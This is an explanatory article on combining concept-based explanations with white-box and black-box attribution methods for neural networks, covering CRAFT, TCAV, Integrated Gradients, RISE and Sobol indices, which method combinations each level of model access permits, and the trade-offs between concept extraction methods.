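# Combining concept-based explanations with white-box and black-box attribution methods

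## Concepts, attribution methods and the two meanings of "black box"

Concept-based explanations and attribution methods are two ways of explaining what a trained neural network does. An attribution method scores each part of an input by how much it affects the network's output; for an image classifier, the scores usually form a heatmap over the pixels. A concept-based explanation describes what the network responds to in terms a person can recognise, such as an object part, a texture or a topic. The two can be combined by using an attribution method to score how much a concept affects the output or to locate the concept in the input. The possible combinations depend largely on how much of the network's interior the user can access.

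*CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2023) describes the difference between a conventional heatmap and a concept-based explanation as one between where a model looks and what it sees there. Its example is a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon, which a ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, labelled "shovel" after training on the labelled photographs of ImageNet. A heatmap marks the pixels that counted towards that answer but doesn't show why they suggest a shovel. The CRAFT method adds two concepts and their positions in the picture: "dirt", which is common in ImageNet's shovel photographs, and "ski pants", which people often wear to clear snow from a driveway. The training photographs probably included no astronaut's trousers.

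People name the concepts that CRAFT finds. For each concept, CRAFT returns a direction inside the network and the image crops that match it best, and a person looks at the crops and decides what they show, such as ski pants. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some concepts are hard to label clearly and that labelling can introduce confirmation bias.

One striking picture is weak evidence that concepts help, so the CRAFT paper also tested the method on people. Participants studied a network's decisions with explanations, then predicted its decisions on new images. The baseline score of 1 was the performance of people who had seen no explanations. On photographs of huskies and wolves, CRAFT scored 1.53, against 1.34 for the best of six heatmap methods. On images of leaves the scores were closer, at 1.15 against 1.13, and on two species of fox no method beat the baseline.

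### Cutting the network in two

Concepts of this kind belong to one layer of the network. Write f for the whole network and cut it at that layer. The first part, g, turns the input x into the numbers at the layer, and the second part, h, turns those numbers into the output:

f(x) = h(g(x))

The numbers a = g(x) are the activations. A concept vector is a direction in the space of activations, that is, a pattern across the layer's units that stands for one concept; much of the literature says "concept activation vector", or CAV. Put the concept vectors side by side as columns and they form a matrix W, the concept bank. For a given input, the concept coefficient uᵢ is a number for how strongly concept i is present. The coefficients and the bank together should roughly rebuild the activations:

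a ≈ uWᵀ

For example, suppose the layer has four units, the vector for "dirt" is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the vector for "ski pants" is (0, 1, 1, 0). An image with coefficients 3 for dirt and 1 for ski pants has the reconstruction (6, 1, 4, 0). If the true activations are (6, 1, 4, 2), the reconstruction error is the difference, (0, 0, 0, 2). CRAFT finds its concept bank by factorising the activations of many image crops into non-negative parts, with far fewer concepts than units. Other extraction methods produce different banks.

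The notation varies between papers. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) swaps CRAFT's g and h. It defines f(x) = g(h(x)), where h produces the activations and g turns them into an answer. It also calls the bank V instead of W, so its g(uVᵀ) means the same as CRAFT's h(uWᵀ).

### White-box attribution methods

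White-box attribution methods use derivatives or pass scores backwards through the network's layers. The oldest one for deep networks is the plain gradient, or saliency, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. It measures how fast the score would change if that pixel changed very slightly, but not how the score would respond to larger changes.

This method can miss an input's effect entirely. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network with one input, whose output equals the input up to 1 and stays at 1 after that. Raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero, so the method gives the input no credit.

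Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the value of the corresponding input. The idea comes from linear models, where a variable's contribution is exactly its coefficient times its value. In the flat example it still gives zero, because the derivative is zero.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, repairs the fault by adding up gradients along a straight path from a neutral baseline x′ (for images, often a black picture) to the actual input:

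IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average gradient is one half and the input changes by 2, so the attribution is 1, which equals the whole change in the output. The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calls.

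SmoothGrad addresses a different problem, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. It averages the gradients from many copies of the input, each with a little random noise added (Fel, 2024, *Sparks of Explainability*, doctoral thesis).

Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, which keep a coarse spatial grid in their inner layers. It takes the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, weights each by its average gradient, adds them up and discards negative values. For a ResNet50, the result is a 7 by 7 grid, which Grad-CAM stretches to the size of the image. The map takes little compute to produce, but because the grid is coarse, it is smooth and lacks fine detail.

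Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer to the input, using its own rules for each type of unit. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks that give identical outputs for every input can receive different LRP scores just because their internal structure differs. According to an analysis that Fel cites, one common version of LRP gives the same result as gradient times input when the baseline is zero and the network has no bias terms.

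### Black-box attribution methods

Black-box attribution methods change the input, run the network again and record how the output changes, without using derivatives. Occlusion, the simplest of them, covers one patch of the image at a time with a uniform colour and takes the drop in the score as that patch's importance. Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021) point out in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* that hiding only one eye or only the mouth in a face may hardly change the score, while hiding both changes it a great deal. Occlusion would therefore rate both as unimportant.

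The remaining methods hide several parts at once. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divides an image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels and greys out random selections of them. It then fits a small linear model to the network's scores for these variants, giving more weight to those close to the original, and uses the model's coefficients as the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues note that the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why a network labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tone is a property of the whole image, so it is easier to state as a concept than to mark on a heatmap.

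*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among players. A feature's score is a weighted average of what it adds to every possible combination of the other features. The number of combinations doubles with each extra feature, so SHAP has to approximate. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) distinguishes Kernel SHAP, which fits a LIME-style regression using only forward runs of the model, from variants that use the structure of a particular type of model. Whether a SHAP method is black-box therefore depends on the variant.

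RISE multiplies the image by thousands of random masks and records the class score for each masked copy. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, define the importance of a pixel λ as the expected score over all the masks M that leave the pixel visible:

S(λ) = E[ f(x ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

where ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. They draw the masks on a small grid and enlarge them smoothly, partly because flipping single pixels can make a network's score jump erratically. The enlarged masks then contain intermediate values as well as 0 and 1. *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a framework that treats many explanation methods as ways of removing features, sets that detail aside and reads RISE in the same way, as the mean prediction when a given pixel is included.

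Sobol-based attribution borrows from sensitivity analysis, which engineers use to find out which inputs drive a complicated simulation. It dims each region by a random amount between 0 and 1 and asks how much of the resulting variation in the score that region accounts for. The total Sobol index of region i is

Sᵢ = E[ Var(output when only region i varies) ] / Var(output)

where the expectation runs over the settings of all the other regions. The index includes every interaction between region i and the rest, so the eye and the mouth would both get their due. Being a share of variance, it can never be negative, and it cannot tell whether a region raises or lowers the score.

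Black-box methods don't need access to a model's internals, but they require a lot of computation. According to Fel, RISE needs about 8,000 forward runs for one explanation, and in 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed around ten minutes to explain one prediction of Google's Inception network. In the Sobol paper, Fel and colleagues report results as good as or better than those of earlier black-box methods with roughly half the forward runs.

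A less obvious problem is that a score may fall because the masked image is unlike anything the network was trained on. Petsiuk and colleagues describe how an oval patch of visible pixels on a blank canvas can make a classifier predict "balloon".

### Does the concept matter, and where is it?

Each of these methods explains a function, which need not map pixels to class scores. Splitting the network at the concept layer gives two other functions. Attribution on the first estimates how much each pixel contributes to a concept, and attribution on the second estimates how much each concept contributes to a class score.

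To find out whether a concept matters to the output, the function to explain is

u ↦ h(uWᵀ)

We can treat the network's output as a function of the concept coefficients by rebuilding the activations from them and running the second half of the network. Any attribution method that scores pixels can then score concepts. Occlusion, for example, sets one coefficient to zero and measures how far the output falls. TCAV, the first concept method of this kind, uses the gradient with respect to a concept, and CRAFT uses the total Sobol index.

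Suppose, with the invented numbers from before, that the "shovel" score is the sum of the first and third units. The reconstruction (6, 1, 4, 0) scores 10. It scores 1 without dirt and 9 without ski pants, so dirt accounts for 9 points and ski pants for 1. The reconstruction error doesn't affect this score, but it would if the score also included the fourth unit. The real network would then output 12 while the reconstruction would still give 10, and neither concept would account for the missing 2 points.

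The importance score is necessary because a network can represent a concept without relying on it. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues give the example of a St Bernard on a lawn. "Grass" may be a good description of part of the activations, but the network might recognise the dog just as well without it. Concept extraction looks for vectors that rebuild the activations well, but the second half of the network may not use them.

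To find out where a concept is in the input, the function to explain is

x ↦ uᵢ(g(x))

The function being explained takes the pixels as input and outputs the coefficient of one concept. CRAFT gets this coefficient from a small optimisation, which finds the non-negative u that makes uWᵀ as close as possible to g(x). To test whether the lower half of the astronaut picture matters for "ski pants", one can cover it, recompute the activations, solve for u again and check whether that concept's coefficient has dropped. Repeating this with many masks gives a concept attribution map, a heatmap for one concept. Gradient methods can also produce such a map, but they need the derivative of the optimisation step, which CRAFT computes.

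This function does not include h, the second half of the network, so a concept attribution map can be sharp and accurate even for a concept that has no influence on the prediction.

| What one wants to know | Function explained | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Which pixels affect the prediction? | x ↦ h(g(x)) | an ordinary heatmap |
| How much does each concept affect the prediction? | u ↦ h(uWᵀ) | one score per concept |
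| Which pixels cause the network to detect concept i? | x ↦ uᵢ(g(x)) | a heatmap for one concept |

Several methods report both a concept's importance and its location. *Visual-TCAV* (2024) pairs a map of each concept with a separate score for its effect, and stresses that two concepts can occupy the same place in an image and still differ greatly in importance. It also warns against adding up its scores, because concepts such as "car" and "wheel" overlap. Integrated Gradients on u ↦ h(uWᵀ), however, gives scores that do sum to the change in the output, since completeness holds whatever the inputs represent. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) builds maps meant to show both where each concept appears and how it contributes to the prediction.

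### A black-box method is not a black-box model

"Black box" has two senses in this literature, and whether a combination is possible depends on which one applies. A black-box attribution method uses no gradients and only observes how a function's output responds to changes in its input. The method is still black-box when the network itself is open to inspection. A black-box model, less ambiguously called a closed model, has internals that outsiders cannot see, typically because a company runs it behind a web interface that accepts inputs and returns outputs. In the Sobol paper, Fel and colleagues mean closed models when they argue that methods which need hidden activations or gradients are useless for networks that third parties supply through web interfaces.

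The astronaut example mixes the two meanings. Its conventional heatmap comes from RISE, a black-box method, but the network is the openly available ResNet50. Petsiuk and colleagues also tested RISE on networks they had downloaded from a public collection. The network's openness hardly matters for pixel heatmaps, because RISE needs only inputs and outputs and would work even on a closed classifier that returned a score.

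The distinction between the two meanings of "black box" matters a great deal when RISE is used to explain a concept. Fel and colleagues write in the CRAFT paper that their approach allows both white-box and black-box methods to produce concept attribution maps, and that black-box methods require only solving a least-squares problem. The claim is correct, but the least-squares problem contains g(x). RISE treats x ↦ uᵢ(g(x)) as a black box, yet evaluating this function requires reading the activations at the chosen layer for every masked image. Scoring a concept's importance also requires passing altered activations back into h. A web interface that returns only a label and a probability allows neither. When a paper describes a concept method as compatible with black-box methods, it usually means that gradients are optional, and rarely that the method works on a closed model.

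Some recent work uses "black box" to mean a closed model. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas and Nair, 2026) requires no access to model weights. A separate vision-language model, which relates pictures to text, finds images that contain the concept. The method then locates the concept in each image, masks that region and measures how the closed model's output changes. It uses no concept bank or activations. A concept here is a region of the image, not a direction inside the network, though both may be called "wheel".

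Other labels are no more reliable. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues, 2021) applies "black-box model" to any model too complex for people to follow, which includes every deep network, open or closed. CRAFT introduces f as a "black-box predictor" and in the next sentence splits it into g and h. Ribeiro and colleagues define "model-agnostic" as treating the original model as a black box, but the same 2021 survey lists LRP as model-agnostic, even though LRP passes its scores through the layers of the network it explains. It is safer to ignore the label, write down the function that a method explains and ask who can evaluate it.

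## Which combinations each level of access allows

To explain a function, one has to be able to evaluate it. The importance of a concept comes from the function u ↦ h(uWᵀ), and its location in the input from x ↦ uᵢ(g(x)). Extraction requires the activations g(x) of many inputs. Four capabilities decide which of these a user can compute:

- Query access means sending any input x and seeing the output f(x).
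- Activation access means reading the activations a = g(x) for any chosen x.
- Activation editing means replacing the activations with chosen numbers a′ and running the rest of the network to get h(a′).
- Gradient access means computing derivatives, either of g with respect to the input or of h with respect to the activations.

People who have downloaded a network's weights have all four capabilities. In other situations, a user may have only some of them, and may even have the gradients of h without those of g.

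### Extracting concepts

Extracting concepts requires access only to activations. CRAFT's factorisation uses the activations of image crops and doesn't involve h. Clustering also needs only activations, as do principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA), two older ways of splitting a matrix into parts. Gradients can help a person name the concept vectors, though they don't help find them. For each concept, Fel and colleagues show image crops alongside a feature visualisation, a synthetic picture optimised to match the concept vector strongly.

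Query access alone can't determine the concept bank unless the user also knows a good deal about how the network is built. For any invertible matrix R, a second network with g′(x) = g(x)R and h′(a) = h(aR⁻¹) gives the same output as the original for every input, because h′ undoes the multiplication by R. No number of queries can therefore tell the two networks apart. But their activations differ, and factorising those activations will generally produce different concept vectors.

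With query access, the concepts have to come from people or from another model. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas and Nair) starts from a list of concept names that the user supplies. *OCCAM* (Russo, Giordano and colleagues, 2026) uses a multimodal language model, Gemma 3, to propose concepts for each image. *UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) uses no photographs. A language model writes a description, an image generator draws it, and the closed classifier scores the picture. The language model then revises the description to raise the score, and repeating these steps produces a list of words that strongly activate the class. All of these concepts are guesses about the closed model, since a word such as "beak" may correspond to nothing in its activations.

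### Scoring importance

Perturbation methods require activation editing, because they run h from activations that real inputs may never produce. In the earlier example, occluding "dirt" leaves only "ski pants", so the method runs h from (0, 1, 1, 0).

A user who can read activations but not edit them can still fit a regression that predicts the network's output from the concept coefficients of real inputs. The regression weights show only association. If most of the St Bernards in the sample stand on lawns, "grass" may get a large weight even if the network doesn't rely on it.

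TCAV takes the derivative of h at activations that real inputs produce, so in principle it doesn't require editing activations. Integrated Gradients requires both gradients and editing, because its path may contain activations that no input produces. In practice, software that computes gradients nearly always permits editing too.

Editing activations also makes it possible to closely approximate TCAV's derivatives without gradient access. The derivative along a concept vector can be estimated by adding a small multiple of the vector to the activations, rerunning h and dividing the change in the output by the size of the step. Ten concepts need only eleven runs, including one for the unaltered activations. The same method is impractical for pixel maps, because a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values and each would need its own run of g.

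With query access alone, the usual approach is to remove a concept from the input and compare the outputs. The alternative is to train a substitute model, such as the post-hoc concept bottleneck model (PCBM) described by Tokas and Nair. The PCBM learns to predict the closed model's outputs from concept scores, and its final-layer weights serve as importance scores. Tokas and Nair object that the PCBM may not be faithful to the closed model and that it doesn't explain individual images.

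### Locating concepts

Locating a concept with a black-box method requires access to activations but not gradients, because the user only recomputes the activations g(x) and the concept coefficients for each altered input. Being able to edit activations does not help with this task.

One set of altered inputs is also enough for every concept, because each least-squares solution contains all the coefficients. If RISE uses 8,000 masked images, their activations can be used to make one map for "dirt" and another for "ski pants". If the user saves these activations, they can also be used to make a map for any concept added to a new bank later.

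White-box maps also need the gradient of g, which CRAFT combines with its derivative of the least-squares step. Fel and colleagues write that this "effectively opens up the toolbox" of both white-box and black-box methods. The claim applies to the activation access and gradient access cells in the last column of the table below. Their Grad-CAM maps belong in the gradient cell, and their Sobol importance scores belong in the middle column under activation editing. CRAFT doesn't belong in the query row.

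In the query row, another model has to find the concept. OCCAM uses SAM 3, a segmentation model that takes text prompts, and Hide and Seek uses the vision-language model SigLIP to compare image patches with the concept's name. The resulting region is where SAM 3 or SigLIP detects the concept, but the model under study may detect it somewhere else or not at all.

The formulas determine what is possible in each cell of the table, and each row assumes the capabilities in the rows above it.

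| Access | Extract concepts | Score their importance | Locate them in the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | Not from activations; names from people (Hide and Seek) or from other models (OCCAM, UNBOX) | Removal from the input (Hide and Seek, OCCAM); substitute model (PCBM) | Segmentation (OCCAM) or image-text matching (Hide and Seek) by another model |
| Activation access | CRAFT's non-negative factorisation, PCA, ICA, clustering | Regression of outputs on coefficients, which shows association only | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE or Sobol on x ↦ uᵢ(g(x)) |
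| Activation editing | CRAFT's factorisation, PCA, ICA, clustering | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE or Sobol on u ↦ h(uWᵀ); approximate TCAV by small steps | Occlusion, LIME, Kernel SHAP, RISE or Sobol on x ↦ uᵢ(g(x)) |
| Gradient access | CRAFT's factorisation, PCA, ICA, clustering; feature visualisation to help with naming | TCAV, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients | Saliency, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM |

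### Five cases

With open weights, every cell is available and the user can cut the network at any layer. CRAFT uses this in a step called recursion. If people can't make sense of a concept, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of image crops that express it most strongly and factorise their activations at an earlier layer, which can separate the concept into clearer sub-concepts. Open weights aren't enough to explain why the network learned a concept, because that depends on the training data, which the publisher may have withheld.

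An embedding service turns an input into a list of numbers. Google's gemini-embedding-001, for example, returns 3,072 numbers for a piece of text, according to Pydantic's documentation. If a user trains a linear classifier on these numbers, the service is g and the classifier is h. The user can read and edit the activations and differentiate h, but has no access to the gradient of g.

If the classifier's score is w · a + b, occlusion, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline all give concept i the same importance, its coefficient times the dot product of w and the concept vector. In the "shovel" example, where these values were 9 for "dirt" and 1 for "ski pants", the total Sobol index gives the same ranking but exaggerates the gap because it squares the contributions. "Dirt" gets 81/82 of the variance, about 99%.

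If a service returns only embeddings, the user can locate concepts by deleting words or masking image regions and paying for a new embedding each time. The user can't compute Grad-CAM or other gradient maps, and can't use CRAFT's recursion because the service doesn't return earlier layers. CRAFT's factorisation also requires activations that are never negative, but embeddings usually contain negative values, so the user has to replace it with PCA or another method.

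All this explains the user's own classifier, not a chat model from the same company, whose hidden layers are different from the embedding.

In the third case, an interface returns class probabilities. The user can produce black-box heatmaps, measure how far the probability falls when they remove a concept from an image, or run UNBOX to find words that characterise a class. If hiding the wheels lowers the probability of "car", the classifier depends on something in that region, perhaps the shape of the wheels or the shadow beneath them. The user can't find out whether the network has a direction for "wheel". Concepts without a location in the image are also difficult to test. Tokas and Nair exclude lighting and happiness because no mask can hide them.

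If the interface returns only labels, small effects go undetected. With two classes, hiding the wheels might lower the probability of "car" from 0.95 to 0.55, but the label would still be "car" and the measured effect would be zero. The user can recover a graded score by hiding random parts of the image many times, both with and without the wheels, and comparing how often the label stays the same. RISE also works with labels, because averaging zeros and ones over thousands of masks gives a fraction. UNBOX works less well with them. It steers its search by whether the latest score is above or below the recent average, but every score is zero until a description happens to produce the right label, so the search has no guidance before then.

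When an interface returns only text, the user has to turn the text into a number, for example by repeatedly asking a yes-or-no question about a photograph and counting the answers. Suppose the model answers "yes" in 90 of 100 runs with the wheels visible and in 60 of 100 with them hidden. The effect is 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6. That is precise enough to detect a concept with a strong effect, but detecting an effect of 3 points would take thousands of runs. The method shows how a change in the input affects the answer, and it works equally well when a topic or a sentence is removed from a prompt. It can't extract the model's internal concepts. Asking the model which concepts it used doesn't solve this problem, because its reply is another output of f and may be wrong about g.

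### What commercial interfaces returned in October 2026

OpenAI's main text models fell into the last of these cases or just short of it. According to *Create chat completion*, OpenAI's reference page for one of its interfaces, a caller can request the log-probability of each token (a word or piece of a word), along with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. These give a graded score without repeated runs. If the word of interest isn't among the 20, the caller knows only that its probability is no higher than that of the least likely one listed.

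The flagship model doesn't provide log-probabilities. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* instructs developers to remove the request for them unless reasoning effort is set to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support that setting, but GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so users can obtain log-probabilities from those two with reasoning switched off. The resulting explanation applies to the model without reasoning, and a concept that matters to its immediate answer may matter less after it has reasoned.

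This affects methods that worked on earlier models. Tokas and Nair tested Hide and Seek on ten captioning systems, including GPT-4o, by adding up the predicted probabilities of words such as "he" and "she" in each caption. On GPT-6 Astra, researchers would have to generate many captions per image and count those words instead.

Neither of OpenAI's two text interfaces provides activations or gradients. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for the newer one, lists the extra outputs a caller can request, including search results, log-probabilities and an encrypted copy of the model's reasoning. The older interface has a setting that adds a number between −100 and 100 to the scores of chosen tokens just before sampling. This changes the final scores after h has produced them, rather than the activations, so it can't test a concept inside the network.

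The evidence for Anthropic's Claude models is less direct. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)* covers an interface for software written to OpenAI's format. It listed log-probabilities as "Always empty" in September 2025, and the Chinese edition, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, had the same entry in June 2026. Neither edition establishes what Anthropic's native interface returns. As of May 2026, Anthropic had no embedding model of its own and referred customers to Voyage AI. Concepts extracted from Voyage's embeddings describe Voyage's network and provide no information about Claude's activations.

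Google offers embeddings, but it is less clear whether it offers log-probabilities. A reply posted no later than December 2025 in the Google developer forum thread *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs* said that Gemini did not yet support them through its OpenAI-compatible interface. The reply doesn't cover Gemini's native interface.

An interface can also behave differently from its documentation. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that asking GPT-5.4 models for alternative tokens caused an error, and that only the chosen token's log-probability came back. A single test request before designing an experiment would reveal such a fault.

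## Choosing a layer and an extraction method

Getting concept vectors from a network's activations requires choosing a layer and an extraction method. One method is to choose a concept first and train a classifier on examples of it. The other is automatic extraction, where an algorithm splits the activations into recurring parts that people then name.

### Vectors from labelled examples

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector together with TCAV. To get a vector for "striped", a user collects photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to tell the two sets apart from their activations at the chosen layer. The concept vector is perpendicular to the classifier's decision boundary and points towards the striped examples. Some of the paper's experiments used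 only 30 concept images from a search engine.

The concept doesn't have to appear in the network's training labels. A user can check a vector by sorting other images by how closely their activations align with it. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because of the suits and ties in the example photographs.

The classifier returns a vector even if the examples have nothing in common. Kim and colleagues flatten a convolutional layer's activations into one list, which for the last grid of a ResNet50 has 7 × 7 × 2,048 = 100,352 numbers. With that many numbers and only a few dozen photographs, a linear classifier can separate almost any two sets. *Concept activation vectors* (2025) notes that high classifier accuracy may be read as a sign that the network has encoded the concept, but this is safe only if the accuracy holds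 on images the classifier wasn't trained on.

Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with different random photographs. Each run gives a TCAV score, the share of a class's images whose class score rises when the activations move slightly along the vector. They discard the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5, the expected score for a meaningless direction.

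In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that the variance of the vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and confirmed the rate on images, tables, text and vision-language models. The variance of the TCAV score often doesn't fall in the same way, because the score counts only the signs of the derivatives, and derivatives close to zero keep changing sign from run to run. Averaging the scores of several runs does reduce their variance.

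To get a stable vector, Wenkmann and Garreau recommend dropping the classifier and subtracting the mean activations of the random examples from those of the concept examples. They cite an average speed-up of about 46 times over logistic regression. The two methods can produce vectors that point in different directions. For example, if unit 1 responds to stripes and bright light, and unit 2 responds only to bright light, the best classifier subtracts unit 2 from unit 1 to cancel the light. Its direction is (1, −1), although stripes change only unit 1. The difference of means is (1, 0) if the concept and random examples are equally bright on average. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, however, the two methods produced very similar vectors.

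Adding random photographs can't remove every source of variation. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier studies in which the vector for one concept changed with the layer, the concept's position in the image and the dataset of examples. In a flattened layer, the vector can depend on position because stripes at the top left and stripes at the bottom right affect different numbers.

Vectors made this way also don't form a concept bank that can reconstruct the activations. A user who tests "striped" and "dotted" learns nothing about what else the layer represents.

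### Extraction as dictionary learning

Automatic extraction starts from the whole set of activations. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues show that the main methods are versions of one problem, known as dictionary learning. Put the activations of many images into a matrix A, one row per image. The task is to find a matrix of coefficients U and a concept bank W that minimise

‖A − UWᵀ‖²

which is the sum of all the squared reconstruction errors. The methods differ in the constraints they put on U and W.

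K-means clustering assigns each image exactly one concept, so every row of U contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The astronaut photograph, for example, could count as "dirt" or as "ski pants", but not both. The concept vectors are the cluster centres. ACE (Automatic Concept-based Explanations) applies K-means to image segments that it has enlarged and surrounded with a plain filler colour.

PCA requires the concept vectors to be at right angles to one another (WᵀW = I) but doesn't constrain the coefficients. It couldn't return both of the earlier vectors, (2, 0, 1, 0) for dirt and (0, 1, 1, 0) for ski pants, because both use the third unit. Fel and colleagues also point out that PCA looks for directions in which the activations vary, so when all the images come from one class, it may overlook a feature they share, such as the dog's head in photographs of dogs.

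Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows no negative numbers in U or W, so concepts can only be added, which tends to produce recognisable parts. ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations) and CRAFT both use NMF. CRAFT applies it to plain rectangular crops, which avoids ACE's filler colour. It also selects images by the network's prediction rather than their true label, because using only correctly classified photographs could hide the network's biases.

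A sparse autoencoder obtains U from a trained neural network, the encoder, and permits only a few non-zero coefficients per input.

### Subspaces as concepts

A single direction may be too narrow for a concept that takes several forms, such as stripes of different widths and angles. Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery (MCD) represents each concept by a subspace, which is a set of several directions. Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, describe the procedure and propose a 2025 successor, HU-MCD. A clustering algorithm groups activations that lie close to a common subspace, and PCA within each group selects its main directions. One more subspace, the orthogonal complement, takes in whatever the concepts leave out. The activations then split exactly into

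a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₖ + a⊥

where aᵢ is the part belonging to concept i and a⊥ is the remainder. If the next step in the network is a linear class score w · a, that score splits into the same parts. In the "shovel" example, the 2 points that neither dirt nor ski pants could account for would appear as the contribution of a⊥. With more layers in between, the sum no longer holds, and Grobrügge and colleagues list this as a limitation.

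HU-MCD finds its candidate concepts with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which outlines objects and their parts. It also passes each outline through the network's layers, so the area outside it has little effect on the network and needs no filler colour. Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people a highlighted image region and asked which of five concepts it belonged to. Participants were right 70% of the time with HU-MCD, 43% with ACE and 31% with the original MCD, compared with 20% expected from guessing.

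The result is good evidence for segmentation but not for subspaces, since MCD also uses subspaces and came last. MCD's concepts were often recognisable but too alike to tell apart. SAM was trained on outlines drawn by people, so its segments suit human viewers, but the network being explained may divide images differently. The study didn't include CRAFT.

### What the choice means for attribution

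The constraints determine how a user computes a new image's coefficients and how the activations change when an attribution method alters those coefficients.

| Source of the concepts | Coefficients for a new input | Can they be negative? | Are rebuilt activations realistic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | dot product with the vector | yes | the vectors aren't meant to rebuild them |
| K-means | nearest cluster centre | no | yes, but every input in a cluster gets the same ones |
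| PCA | multiplication by W | yes | may contain impossible negative values |
| NMF | a small optimisation for each input | no | never negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | one pass through the trained encoder | usually not | negative values possible |
| Subspaces (MCD, HU-MCD) | projection, giving several numbers per concept | yes | exact with the remainder included |

Black-box methods repeat the optimisation for every perturbed input. A RISE map with 8,000 masked images requires solving 8,000 small least-squares problems with NMF, while PCA needs one matrix multiplication for the whole set. NMF coefficients also depend non-linearly on the activations. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues suspect that this non-linearity helps NMF find good concepts, but they don't test the idea.

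K-means coefficients take little compute but are unsuitable for gradient maps. A small change in the pixels nearly always leaves the image in the same cluster, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. A user can apply gradient methods to the distance from the cluster centre instead.

Negative coefficients can distort importance scores when an attribution method removes concepts. Most convolutional networks contain ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. PCA might split the reconstruction (6, 1, 4, 0) into (5, 0, 5, 0) and (1, 1, −1, 0), which are at right angles. Occluding the first component leaves −1 in the third unit, a value that a ReLU never produces. The second half of the network then processes activations unlike any in its training, and the importance score partly reflects its response to them. With NMF, removing a concept can't make a unit negative, although the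 remaining combination may still be one that no real image produces. With K-means, removing the only concept sets every unit to zero.

Activations in most transformer layers, like embeddings, include negative values, which rules out NMF. Semi-NMF, a common replacement, keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative values in the concept vectors.

### How much the concepts leave out

Fel and colleagues compared PCA, K-means and NMF on the penultimate layer of a ResNet50, an EfficientNetV2 and a MobileNetV2. They used ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class, so most of these were presumably crops. The results for ResNet50 were:

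| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reconstruction error (lower is better) | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| Share of coefficients that are zero | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Change in the concepts between subsets of the data (lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Distance from a rebuilt activation to the nearest real one (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Distance between the distributions of real and rebuilt activations (lower is better) | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

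The error ranking was the same on all three networks, and so was the stability ranking. Fel and colleagues reasonably prefer NMF as a compromise, since it rebuilds the activations almost as well as PCA and its concepts change much less when the data change.

Relative error is normally the length of the error divided by the length of the activations. In the astronaut example, the activations (6, 1, 4, 2) have length √57, or about 7.5, and the error (0, 0, 0, 2) has length 2, so the relative error is 0.26. In a least-squares fit, the squared lengths of the reconstruction and the error add up to the squared length of the activations, here 53 + 4 = 57. The unexplained share of the squared length is therefore the relative error squared, which is 7% in the example. An error of 0.57 leaves about 32% unexplained, not 57%. For ResNet50, the unexplained share is about 29% with PCA, 32% with NMF and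 44% with K-means. For MobileNetV2, NMF's error was 0.75, which leaves more than half unexplained.

Most of this loss comes from the small number of concepts. K-means uses one concept per image, so a zero share of 0.95 implies a bank of only 20 concepts for a layer with 2,048 units. PCA provably has the smallest squared error of any bank of a given size, so switching from NMF to another method could reduce the error only from 0.57 to about 0.54. A larger reduction would need more concepts, which people would have to inspect and name.

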